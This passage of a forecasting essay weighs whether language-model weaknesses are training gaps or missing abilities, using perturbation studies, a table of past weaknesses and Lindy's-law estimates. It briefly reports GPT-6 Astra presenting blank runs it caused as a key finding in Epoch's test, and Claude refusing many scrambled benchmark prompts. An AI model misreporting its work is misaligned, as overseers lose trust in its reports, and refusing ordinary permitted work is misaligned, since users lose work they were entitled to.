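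They did not retest the irrelevant clauses, where the drops are far too large to be chance. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) has newer results on irrelevant text. It changes the same 100 problems in seven ways, each at five levels. GPT-4o mini fell below 80% of its normal accuracy on some versions with irrelevant or padded text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them well.

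All four models in the study did badly when the problem came with conflicting instructions or rested on an impossible premise. Given an impossible premise, they calculated an answer instead of objecting. Both failures might be signs of a missing ability, but a gap in training is a simpler explanation for the second. School problems nearly always have an answer, so the models had little practice at rejecting a problem. As for conflicting instructions, a model that obeys an added instruction to disregard the problem may be reasoning well about whom to obey.

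If models pass both the original questions and fresh variants, they have learned something more general than the answers, which is evidence of a training gap. Passing only the originals is weaker evidence of a missing ability, because a model that could have learned more from broader training might also fail the variants if its training was narrow.

### The trend across sizes and generations

A weakness that shrinks as models grow is probably a training gap. For example, in the table above, accuracy on problems with irrelevant clauses rises from 18% for the smallest model to 77% for o1-preview, even though all four models score at least 85% on the original problems. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that inserting superfluous steps into a model's reasoning substantially reduced accuracy only for the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3B, where it dropped by 6%.

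Comparing models by size can lead to a different conclusion from comparing them by generation. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated mathematics problems in one reply and scored only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) at every size from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that earlier reasoning interferes with later reasoning, and that the standard attention mechanism causes this. If so, increasing size alone would not help. But the leading closed models lost less accuracy, possibly because their developers had already found a way around the problem.

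The same paper scrambles competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, and tells the model how to unscramble them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, whereas some open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower, but this was because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues report those refusals separately, and a forecaster should not count them as failures of reasoning.

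Comparing sizes within one family of models shows whether scaling up the same methods helps, while comparing generations shows whether developers are solving the problem by any means, including new methods. For instance, o1-preview did better than GPT-4o on irrelevant clauses partly because OpenAI had trained it to reason, which was a new method in 2024. Without that training, GPT-4o had already done much better than smaller models. When only a new method raises the score, the weakness was a missing ability at the time, even if it did not last long.

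It also takes more than a few games or prompts to establish a trend. One commenter on Sotala's post played chess against three OpenAI models, and the results wrongly suggested that newer models play worse. The newest, o4-mini-high, allowed checkmate within six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 decent moves before it lost track of the pieces.

### Asking the model to check its work

If a model finds its own mistake when asked to check, it had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it. Training can teach it to check more often, so this result suggests a training gap rather than a missing ability.

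The wording of the request matters. Telling Claude that federal agents have no need to pose as inspectors gives away the answer, so its quick agreement shows very little. Sotala's toddler test was better: in a new conversation, Claude read the scene it had written and judged the child to be between four and seven, depending on the passage. It then easily rewrote the scene for a younger child. By contrast, Claude failed to repair move 7 of the sliding puzzle even when its attention was on that move.

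Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. Sotala got opposite verdicts on the same character by calling the character's behaviour realistic in one prompt and unrealistic in another. A fair test would therefore ask a neutral question, such as whether anything is wrong, after correct answers as well as wrong ones, because a model that "corrects" both has not found its mistake.

The evidence here is mostly anecdotal, and a failure to self-correct is ambiguous because a model that never learned a fact can't use it to catch an error, however general its reasoning. So this test deserves less weight than the trend.

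### Training on one task and testing on its relatives

Sotala's central claim is that training does not carry over. The most direct test is to train a model on one task and then try it on others that need the same ability. If the model also improves on the untrained tasks, more training should eventually remove the weakness. If it improves only on the trained task, developers will have to deal with each new case separately, and an AGI would meet too many new cases for that.

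Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a small version of this test. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 arithmetic problems with one extra condition, then tested it on problems with two. Its scores rose slightly on new problems of the kind it had trained on and fell on the harder ones. The researchers took this as a sign that more training data would not improve models' reasoning.

That was too much to conclude from one small model, because narrow training on a small model shows little about what broad training can do for a large one. In the same paper, o1-preview, which had better training, scored 95.4% with one extra condition and 94.0% with two, a drop of only 1.4 points.

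Sotala also quotes a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues trained models on a family of logic puzzles. The models became nearly perfect on the training puzzles but still struggled with slight variations of them. Even so, the training consistently improved their performance on puzzles they had not seen. Transfer is a matter of degree, so the useful measure is how much of the gain on the trained task carries over to related tasks.

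The coaching failure suggests a simpler test for people who can't train a model themselves, which is to try models on both the original task and related ones. In a brief test, GPT-4.5 seemed to follow the instruction to ask one question at a time. A later comment on the post describes a closely related failure in a different model. When Claude Opus 4 checked whether a coach's messages kept to a maximum of ten sentences, it repeatedly reported that messages of fewer than ten sentences broke the limit. To learn much from such results, a tester would have to choose the related tasks before seeing how the models do on them, because otherwise it is too easy to keep looking until something fails.

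People should take the same test as the model where possible. Herd's point about human learners means that a model's weak transfer is a problem for AGI only if human experts transfer what they learn better.

### Mathematical limits on the architecture

Sometimes a theorem shows that a network of a given design cannot solve a class of problems, however it is trained. Such a result could be very strong evidence of a missing ability, but it may not apply to a model as people use it.

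A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next word fragment. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers can carry out, the model can't answer it in one go. Transformers also fail to generalise on tasks that need a structured memory, according to work by Delétang and colleagues that Mirzadeh and colleagues cite in their review of the theory. One such task is checking that brackets match, however deeply they are nested.

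Step-by-step reasoning lifts many of these limits. Each fragment that the model writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as a memory, and each new fragment gets another pass through all the layers. A model that can't take 100 steps at once can take one, write down the result, and take the next. Some problems would need a huge amount of text, but tools can reduce it, as they did when Claude wrote a program for the sliding puzzle.

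Before treating a theorem as evidence about AGI, a forecaster should check whether it still holds when the model can write out its reasoning and run programs. The forecaster should also check that human experts can do the task with pencil, paper and a computer.

When theory shows that written reasoning removes a limit, it shows only that a model could succeed, which is little evidence of what the model will learn. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment, the models had room to write down every move of the 8-disk puzzle but still made illegal moves.

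### From test results to likelihood ratios

The table below gives a rough likelihood ratio for each test, based on judgement rather than measurement. A ratio above 1 favours a missing ability, and a ratio below 1 favours a training gap.

One test is to ask the model to check its work. Perhaps a model with a training gap would find and fix its mistake 60% of the time, and a model with a missing ability 30% of the time. A successful correction would then halve the odds that the ability is missing rather than untrained (30/60), and a failed one would multiply them by 1.75 (70/40). Readers who disagree with these percentages can substitute their own.

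| Test | Result favouring a training gap | Ratio | Result favouring a missing ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh variants | Models that pass the original also pass the variants | 1/3 | They pass the original and fail the variants | 2 |
| Trend on fresh questions | Steady improvement with size and generation | 1/3 | No improvement over several generations while other abilities grow | 3 |
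| Neutral request to check | The model finds and fixes the mistake | 1/2 | It repeats the mistake or changes things at random | 1.75 |
| Training on one task | Untrained relatives improve too | 1/4 | Only the trained task improves | 4 |
| Mathematical limit | None known, or written reasoning lifts it | about 1 | The limit holds even with written reasoning and tools | 10 or more |

These ratios assume a careful test on current models, so a weaker test should have a ratio closer to 1. For example, accuracy on the irrelevant clauses of 2024 rose steadily with better models, which gives a ratio of 1/3. The training experiment on Phi-3.5 would have a ratio of 4 at face value, but it used one small model and a different kind of added difficulty, so 1.5 is more reasonable. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1/2, so a forecaster who began with even odds would end at 1 to 2, or a 33% chance that an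 ability was missing.

Multiplying the ratios is only correct when the results are independent, which they often aren't. A model that improves with each generation will usually do better on fresh variants too, so counting both results at full strength would count much of the same evidence twice. The forecaster can instead keep the ratio for the more informative result and move the other most of the way towards 1.

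## How often past weaknesses were overcome, and how fast

A forecaster needs starting odds to multiply by the likelihood ratios above, and can get them from the record of past weaknesses. People have been pointing out what language models can't do since GPT-2, and many of their claims have dates, so a forecaster can work out how many of these weaknesses later models overcame and how long that took.

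### Everyday prompts and a pushed table

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a set of easy prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. GPT-2 gave a total of five when a prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same with GPT-3. It wrote "You are now dead" after a story in which somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

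Marcus thought GPT-2's failures suggested it was time to consider other approaches. He did not call them proof, and in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* he complained that the blogger Scott Alexander had said he did.

Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, tried the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. He judged that it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 prompts. In March 2023, GPT-4 got all 15 right, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023).

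Some of the improvement up to 2022 may have been luck. Marcus and Davis had first tried their prompts on a game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly. Suppose a model gets each of 12 prompts right half the time, and testers keep the six it happened to fail. On a second try, the same model would get about three of those six right without having improved. Luck can't explain GPT-4's perfect score, though, because a model with an even chance on each prompt would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 tries.

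Readers of the GPT-4 results also suspected that its training data had included the prompts. It probably had, but the blog posts that printed the prompts mostly gave GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying those answers would not have helped much. One reader reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more definite prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so a language model would never learn it, however powerful. GPT-4 could answer questions about this 14 months later.

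Some predictions are too broad to check this way. In an essay that Marcus quotes in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". They named no task that would settle the question, and leading models no longer train on language alone.

### Planning puzzles

In Blocksworld, the solver moves blocks one at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. In June 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-3 almost always failed at it. In May 2023 they added results for a disguised version, which replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones but keeps the same logic. GPT-4 solved about 4% of those puzzles.

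A year later, eggsyntax's *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) identified what seemed the best evidence against general reasoning in language models: results on Blocksworld puzzles, a study of planning and scheduling, and the ARC-AGI puzzles described below. Four months after that, the follow-up post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, up from a previous best of 57.6%, and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The scheduling study was found to be full of errors. Eggsyntax now expected AGI sooner.

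The Blocksworld finding was already two years old when eggsyntax chose it, so four months understates how long the weakness lasted. Someone who has just heard of a new weakness needs to know the time from the first report, which for ordinary Blocksworld was 27 months. The disguised version, on which o1-preview scored 52.8%, should not count as overcome. The two versions have the same logic, so the 45-point difference means that much of o1-preview's skill depended on familiar words.

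### The ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers are little help.

In 2024, GPT-4o solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI puzzles and o1-preview solved 21%. Even after the quick progress on Blocksworld, eggsyntax gave only a 20% chance that language models on their own would be first to reach 85%, the score required for the grand prize. The next month, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, though it used far more computation than the prize rules allowed and OpenAI had trained it on most of the public practice puzzles.

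Chollet and colleagues had already made a harder version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 3% on it. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private puzzles, where contestants' systems run offline, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. Those contestants built their systems for this one test, so their success is weaker evidence of a general ability.

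ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1% at launch.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the scaffold. Greg Kamradt explains the difference in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it was above 98% at both settings, so the model was limited mostly by its memory of the game.

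The 99.9% score with the scaffold seems the fairer figure for a timeline, because a person playing the game also remembers their own reasoning, and a working AI system would normally have such a scaffold. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to crediting the model with that score. A stricter forecaster can treat the test as unsolved, since the best standard score in November was Claude's 79%, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

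ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact shorthand and used it to plan. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. It is also unclear whether the model learned to do this through ordinary training, which would make the earlier weakness a training gap, or whether OpenAI had to build in something new, which would make it a missing ability. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how the system works.

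### FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched its hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

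Progress on the Riemann hypothesis surprised people even more. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that in September 2024 Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve it. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 as the date for a solution. The central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July 2026, and it was still 2035 days before Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof that November.

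Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many users of such sites don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. Claude did no better when someone asked it for a forecast, giving the proof a 0.05% chance within 40 days and calling anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

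Being unable to prove the Riemann hypothesis was not a weakness in the usual sense, because no human could prove it either. Claude also had help from Alpöge, who found the approach and guided the work until near the end. The case is included here because it tests the forecasts of people who said something was years away.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his job in February 2026. AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch then built a larger test from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the test's 11 tasks and the six models tested.

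*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which graders check each piece of a model's work against the requirements an employee would have to meet. In October, the best models met 65% of these requirements on average, and every piece of work would have needed revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what those models could do.

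By November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but Hong found that no model had yet met the full standard on any task. A model's average can rise a long way before it passes any task. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). At 97% for each requirement, it would pass 74% of the time.

The count of zero is also partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will show no successes, however fast models improve. If the chart task was not among the 11 tasks, a fairer count would be one success out of 12.

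### Thirteen weaknesses and how long they lasted

The table below lists these cases and two from earlier sections. A weakness counts as overcome when a model reaches the target set for it or, if nobody set one, gets nearly everything right. Times run from the first prominent report of the weakness.

| Weakness | Raised by | Overcome | Months | Mainly through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet, Nov 2019 | Dec 2024 | 61 | Training for reasoning, targeted training |
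| Nine everyday prompts | Marcus, Jan 2020 | Mar 2023 | 38 | Scale |
| Six short stories | Marcus and Davis, Aug 2020 | Mar 2023 | 31 | Scale |
| Object on a pushed table | LeCun, Jan 2022 | Mar 2023 | 14 | Scale |
| Blocksworld | Valmeekam and colleagues, June 2022 | Sept 2024 | 27 | Training for reasoning |
| Disguised Blocksworld | Valmeekam and colleagues, May 2023 | Not by Sept 2024 | 16+ | – |
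| Riemann hypothesis | Marcus, Sept 2024 | Nov 2026 | 26 | Reasoning, guidance from an expert |
| Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems | Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oct 2024 | June 2025 | 8 | Training for reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Chollet and colleagues, May 2025 | Nov 2026 | 18 | Reasoning, perhaps targeted training |
| Tower of Hanoi by hand | Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025 | Not by July 2025 | 1+ | – |
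| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch AI, July 2025 | Sept 2026 | 14 | Reasoning |
| Epoch AI's own work | Ho, Feb 2026 | Not by Nov 2026 | 9+ | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, Mar 2026 | Sept 2026 | 6 | Reasoning, better scaffold |

The date for irrelevant clauses is the release date of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which handled such text well in Golsefid's tests. Sotala's puzzles and coaching task are not in the table because Sotala never doubted that a little training would fix the models' failures on them.

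Models overcame 10 of the 13 weaknesses (77%), in a median of 22 months. That median is too low as an estimate for all 13 because it leaves out the three weaknesses that have lasted. It would also be wrong to treat those three as permanent, since nobody knows how long they will last. The weakness on disguised Blocksworld puzzles, for example, is only known to have lasted at least 16 months.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some of the patients are still alive. Their solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, keeps each case in the calculation for as long as anyone was following it and then removes it without counting it as either a success or a failure. Whenever a weakness falls, the share still open shrinks in proportion to the number of cases still in the calculation:

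| Months since first report | Cases still followed | Overcome at that point | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| 8 | 11 | 1 | 83% |
| 14 | 9 | 2 | 65% |
| 18 | 6 | 1 | 54% |
| 26 | 5 | 1 | 43% |
| 27 | 4 | 1 | 32% |
| 31 | 3 | 1 | 22% |
| 38 | 2 | 1 | 11% |
| 61 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

At 14 months, for instance, two of the nine remaining weaknesses were overcome, so the share still open dropped from 83% to 65% (83% × 7/9). That share first falls below half at 26 months, which is the median. About 46% of weaknesses were overcome within two years. The last row shows 0% only because the longest-lasting weakness in this small table was overcome, and doesn't mean that every weakness eventually will be.

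With so few cases, one decision can change the median noticeably. Leaving out the Riemann hypothesis lowers it to 18 months. Counting from June 2024 for ARC-AGI-1 and the two Blocksworld cases, when eggsyntax wrote about them, lowers it to 14 months. Treating ARC-AGI-3 as unsolved does not change it.

Weaknesses also seem to be overcome faster now. The median time to solve one is 31 months for the six raised before 2024 and 14 months for the seven raised since, and an estimated 78% of the newer ones are solved within two years. Counting only solved cases would have exaggerated the speed-up, because a weakness found in March 2026 can't yet have taken three years to solve. The method accounts for this by including the open cases, but seven is still a very small sample.

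### Starting odds for a missing ability

The same table gives a rough estimate of how often a weakness turns out to be a missing ability. In 3 of the 13 cases (23%), ARC-AGI-1 and the two versions of Blocksworld, the big improvement came only with training for reasoning, which was a new method at the time. Epoch's tasks and the Tower of Hanoi could turn out either way. If both need new methods, the share is 5 of 13 (38%).

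A reasonable starting probability that an ability is missing is therefore 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If the tests from the previous section halve those odds, they become 3 to 14, a probability of about 18%.

This estimate assumes that the successes of 2026 came from developing known methods further. Developers publish little about how they train their models. If the results on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis came from an undisclosed new method, the share of missing abilities would be at least 7 out of 13. Those abilities would then have been missing for at most about two years.

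### Why the record may mislead

People remember a confident prediction better when it fails spectacularly, so a table of well-known cases probably contains too many weaknesses that models overcame. The Riemann hypothesis is in the table because Claude helped to prove it. P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve, is just as famous, and Häggström notes that Alexander used it in 2019 as an example of a distant goal for AI. It could as easily have been the table's example from mathematics, but it is still open.

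Choosing examples after the fact is a particular problem in mathematics, where there are thousands of open questions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving an open problem. Such a list of successes is weak evidence of how the same models would do on a problem that somebody else picked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because people had named it as a warning sign long before any AI could attempt it.

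Most of the weaknesses in the table also involve answers that are easy to check, which makes them unusually easy to train on. The same is true of games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch's tasks are the only case in the table that depends mainly on expert judgement, and they are still open. But in November they had been open for only nine months, and 83% of the other weaknesses were also still open at that age, so it is too early to say that weaknesses on tasks like these take longer to overcome.

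A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. O1-preview did far worse on Blocksworld when the problems used unfamiliar words, and o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test but 3% on the second. The second test was also harder, so not all of that drop is evidence that o3's skill was narrow.

Other flaws in the record make progress look slower than it was. Months may have passed before anyone tested for a weakness again. For example, GPT-4 was probably not the first model to understand a pushed table. Weaknesses that developers fix within weeks also seldom become famous enough to be included. The cases are not independent either, since GPT-4 alone accounts for three of the ten successes, so the table contains less information than 13 independent cases would.

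For a newly found weakness on tasks with checkable answers, the cases since 2024 are the best guide. Of those weaknesses, 78% were overcome within two years, but a forecast should be lower because some of the successes may have been too narrow to count. If a third of them were, the figure would be 52%, so a forecaster might start from about 50%. For work that needs expert judgement, perhaps 35% is reasonable, but that is mostly a guess.

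### Sotala's opposite count

In the discussion below *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Sotala in effect replies to eggsyntax by pointing to the opposite pattern, saying that every claim that the newest model has moved beyond templates has turned out to be wrong.

There is also good evidence that new models keep failing in surprising ways, since all seven models discussed here did. Marcus found basic failures in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2022, before GPT-4 came out, he offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in it within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022) because he expected Marcus to win. In early 2023, Marcus wrote in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that OpenAI had dealt with many individual mistakes, but that its latest model still got easy word problems wrong. Later,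 o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe, o3 failed ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a discovery.

Both counts can be right. Suppose people find four notable weaknesses a year, and each lasts two years on average. About eight will then be unsolved at any time, so people will always find something wrong with each new model, even though every weakness is eventually overcome.

A system only slightly short of AGI would still fail Sotala's test, so the test can't show how far away AGI is. The kind of failure is more informative. In 2020, GPT-2 could not give the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each. In November 2026, Mollick wrote that the remaining problems were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. A reader of the GPT-4 results argued that if some class of problems really does stay hard for language models, somebody should be able to build a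 benchmark that they keep failing. The ARC-AGI tests are the closest to such an attempt, and they lasted 61, 18 and 6 months.

Alexander saw the limits of this argument. Someone could fix whatever fault a critic pointed out in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and the critic could still rightly say that it had no real intelligence. If Sotala's explanation is right, new kinds of failure will also keep appearing after developers fix the old ones, and so far they have.

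The table helps estimate when models will overcome a particular weakness. AGI also requires that no other serious weakness remains, including any that nobody has found yet. Expecting one weakness to be gone by 2028 is therefore not enough reason to forecast AGI for 2028.

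## How often new methods arrive when one is needed

If a weakness turns out to be a missing ability, AGI can't arrive until somebody finds a method that supplies it. There are several ways to estimate the probability of finding one within a given time. The simplest uses only the time since the last comparable discovery.

### Lindy's law

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, accepts for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, but disputes the common conclusion that AGI must therefore be far off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong at the transformer and the language model. On their view, AGI needs an advance about as large as the transformer (2017), or at most one as large as modern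 deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

Alexander estimates the wait for the next big advance using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as much longer as it has lasted already. When he wrote, nine years had passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally big advance.

The rule gives a full set of odds as well as a median. Suppose a forecaster looks in on a gap at a random moment. The fraction of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t years have passed and the gap ends within x more, its whole length is at most t + x, so at least t/(t + x) of it is over. The chance of that is 1 − t/(t + x), which simplifies to:

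chance of an arrival within x years = x/(t + x)

For the transformer, t is 9, so the chance of an arrival within three years is 3/12, or 25%. For deep learning, t is 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

| An advance as large as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
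| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% column because three to five years is about how long many people expect AGI to take if language models are enough. The same formula gives a one in four chance that the next transformer takes more than 27 years, and someone with a long timeline could fairly emphasise that instead.

A companion essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), applies the rule to the present trend in AI progress. Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser that has a sign giving the time of its last eruption. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, and quite likely if it was ten minutes ago. Dating the era of rapid scaling from 2019, he calculates a 22% (2/9) chance that the trend ends within two years. He offers this as a default for people who distrust every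 detailed model of AI progress.

### When the rule can be trusted

The formula can also be derived without assuming a random moment, an assumption that may seem a weak basis for a forecast. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) supposes that an event has the same chance of happening every year, but that nobody knows what that chance is. If every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally plausible at the start, each year without the event makes the high rates less plausible. After a while, the chance of going another x years without the event is t/(t + x), as before. The expected wait grows even though the process has not changed, because the observer has learned that the rate is probably low.

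The physicist Richard Gott used this reasoning in 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old. He predicted that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, which are the 25% and 75% points of the formula above with t = 8. It fell 20 years later. In 1993 Gott made similar predictions, with 95% ranges, for the 44 plays then running on Broadway. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his ranges.

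But a rule can be right on average and still be a poor guide to a particular case. Ord shows that if someone estimated every person's remaining years as equal to their current age, in every year of their lives, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. Yet the rule would give a 90-year-old another 90 years, and anyone who has seen a table of human lifespans can do much better. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of Gott's method, likewise argues that once Gott knew the Berlin Wall was eight years old, he should have started with what he already believed about how long such walls last, ruled out anything under eight years, and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

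AI forecasters do have other information, including the lengths of earlier gaps. Alexander's list of landmarks has neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, and then nothing until deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years after the perceptron, the formula would have given a 50% chance of the next landmark by 1985. The wait from 1976 was actually 34 years. This doesn't refute the rule, which gave a 21% chance (9/43) of a wait at least that long, but it shows that the wait can be much longer than the median estimate.

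### Which landmarks to count

To use the earlier gaps, a forecaster can assume that landmarks arrive at a constant average rate r per year. The chance of at least one within x years is then 1 − e^(−rx). The result depends heavily on which landmarks the forecaster counts.

After the transformer, Alexander lists chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and training for reasoning in 2024. Starting from deep learning in 2010, the gaps are 7, 5 and 2 years, or three new methods in 14 years. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 47%. If only neural networks, the multi-layer perceptron, deep learning and the transformer were large enough to count, then three new methods came after the first in the 62 years from about 1955 to 2017, and the chance is 13.5%.

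| Method | Within 3 years | Within 4 years (end of 2030) | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, 2 years since training for reasoning | 60% | 67% | 83% |
| Constant rate, 3 arrivals in 14 years | 47% | 58% | 88% |
| Lindy's law, 9 years since the transformer | 25% | 31% | 53% |
| Lindy's law, 16 years since deep learning | 16% | 20% | 38% |
| Constant rate, 3 arrivals in 62 years | 13.5% | 18% | 38% |

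The short list stops at 2024, so it leaves out the two years since then, which had no new entry. Including them lowers the three-year figure from 47% to 43%. The long list depends on hindsight, because it contains only what turned out to lead to language models. Someone could reasonably add backpropagation, the standard way of training networks with several layers, which became popular in 1986, and this would split the 43-year gap.

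Which list of rates to use depends on what it would take to fix the weakness. The three past weaknesses that required a new method all required the same one, training for reasoning, which builds on the transformer rather than replacing it. The faster rates are a better guide for a single weakness of that kind, while the slower rates suit someone who thinks the transformer itself is the obstacle.

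A new method also has to fix the weakness that was found. Training on human feedback made chatbots possible but did not enable models to solve Blocksworld, and models trained for reasoning solved only about half of the disguised puzzles. If each new method has a 50% chance of fixing the weakness, useful methods arrive at half the rate, and the 47% drops to about 27%.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

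In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published five years before Alexander's essay, Davidson (2021) of the funder Open Philanthropy explained what is wrong with using such a rule for AGI and how to fix it. Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened. After n failures in a row, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Davidson counted each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, usually considered the start of AI research, as one failed attempt to build AGI. The 64 failures by the end of 2020 gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Lindy's law gives the same answer for those 16 years, since 16/(64 + 16) is also 20%.

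The trouble is what the rule implies about the beginning. In Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, the example is the Dartmouth researchers themselves. They should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Few inventions are that easy, so Davidson lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If it is 1/X, the chance in the next year after n failures is 1/(X + n), and the chance of success within x years is:

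x/(X + n + x − 1)

Davidson chose 1/300 as a central value for the starting yearly chance of AGI, after looking at how long it took to develop other ambitious technologies and to prove famous conjectures. This lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to about 4% (16/379). Because the starting value is so low, 64 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance to 1/364.

Davidson's final estimate, which also accounts for growth in research and computing power, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It is unsuitable as a current forecast of AGI because Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems are, and they have become far more capable since 2021. But the method also works for the narrower question of when the next big advance will come. If the chance of an advance in the first year is 1 in X, the method in effect adds X − 1 years to the time already waited under Lindy's law.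 Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of another transformer-sized advance in the first year after 2017 was 1 in 10. After nine years without one, the chance in the next three is 3/21, or 14%, compared with Alexander's 25%.

So Alexander's figure depends on an unstated assumption that such advances might have been very easy to find. He calls Lindy's law the default "in conditions of true ignorance", but few people who follow AI know so little about it.

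### How much came from a few innovations

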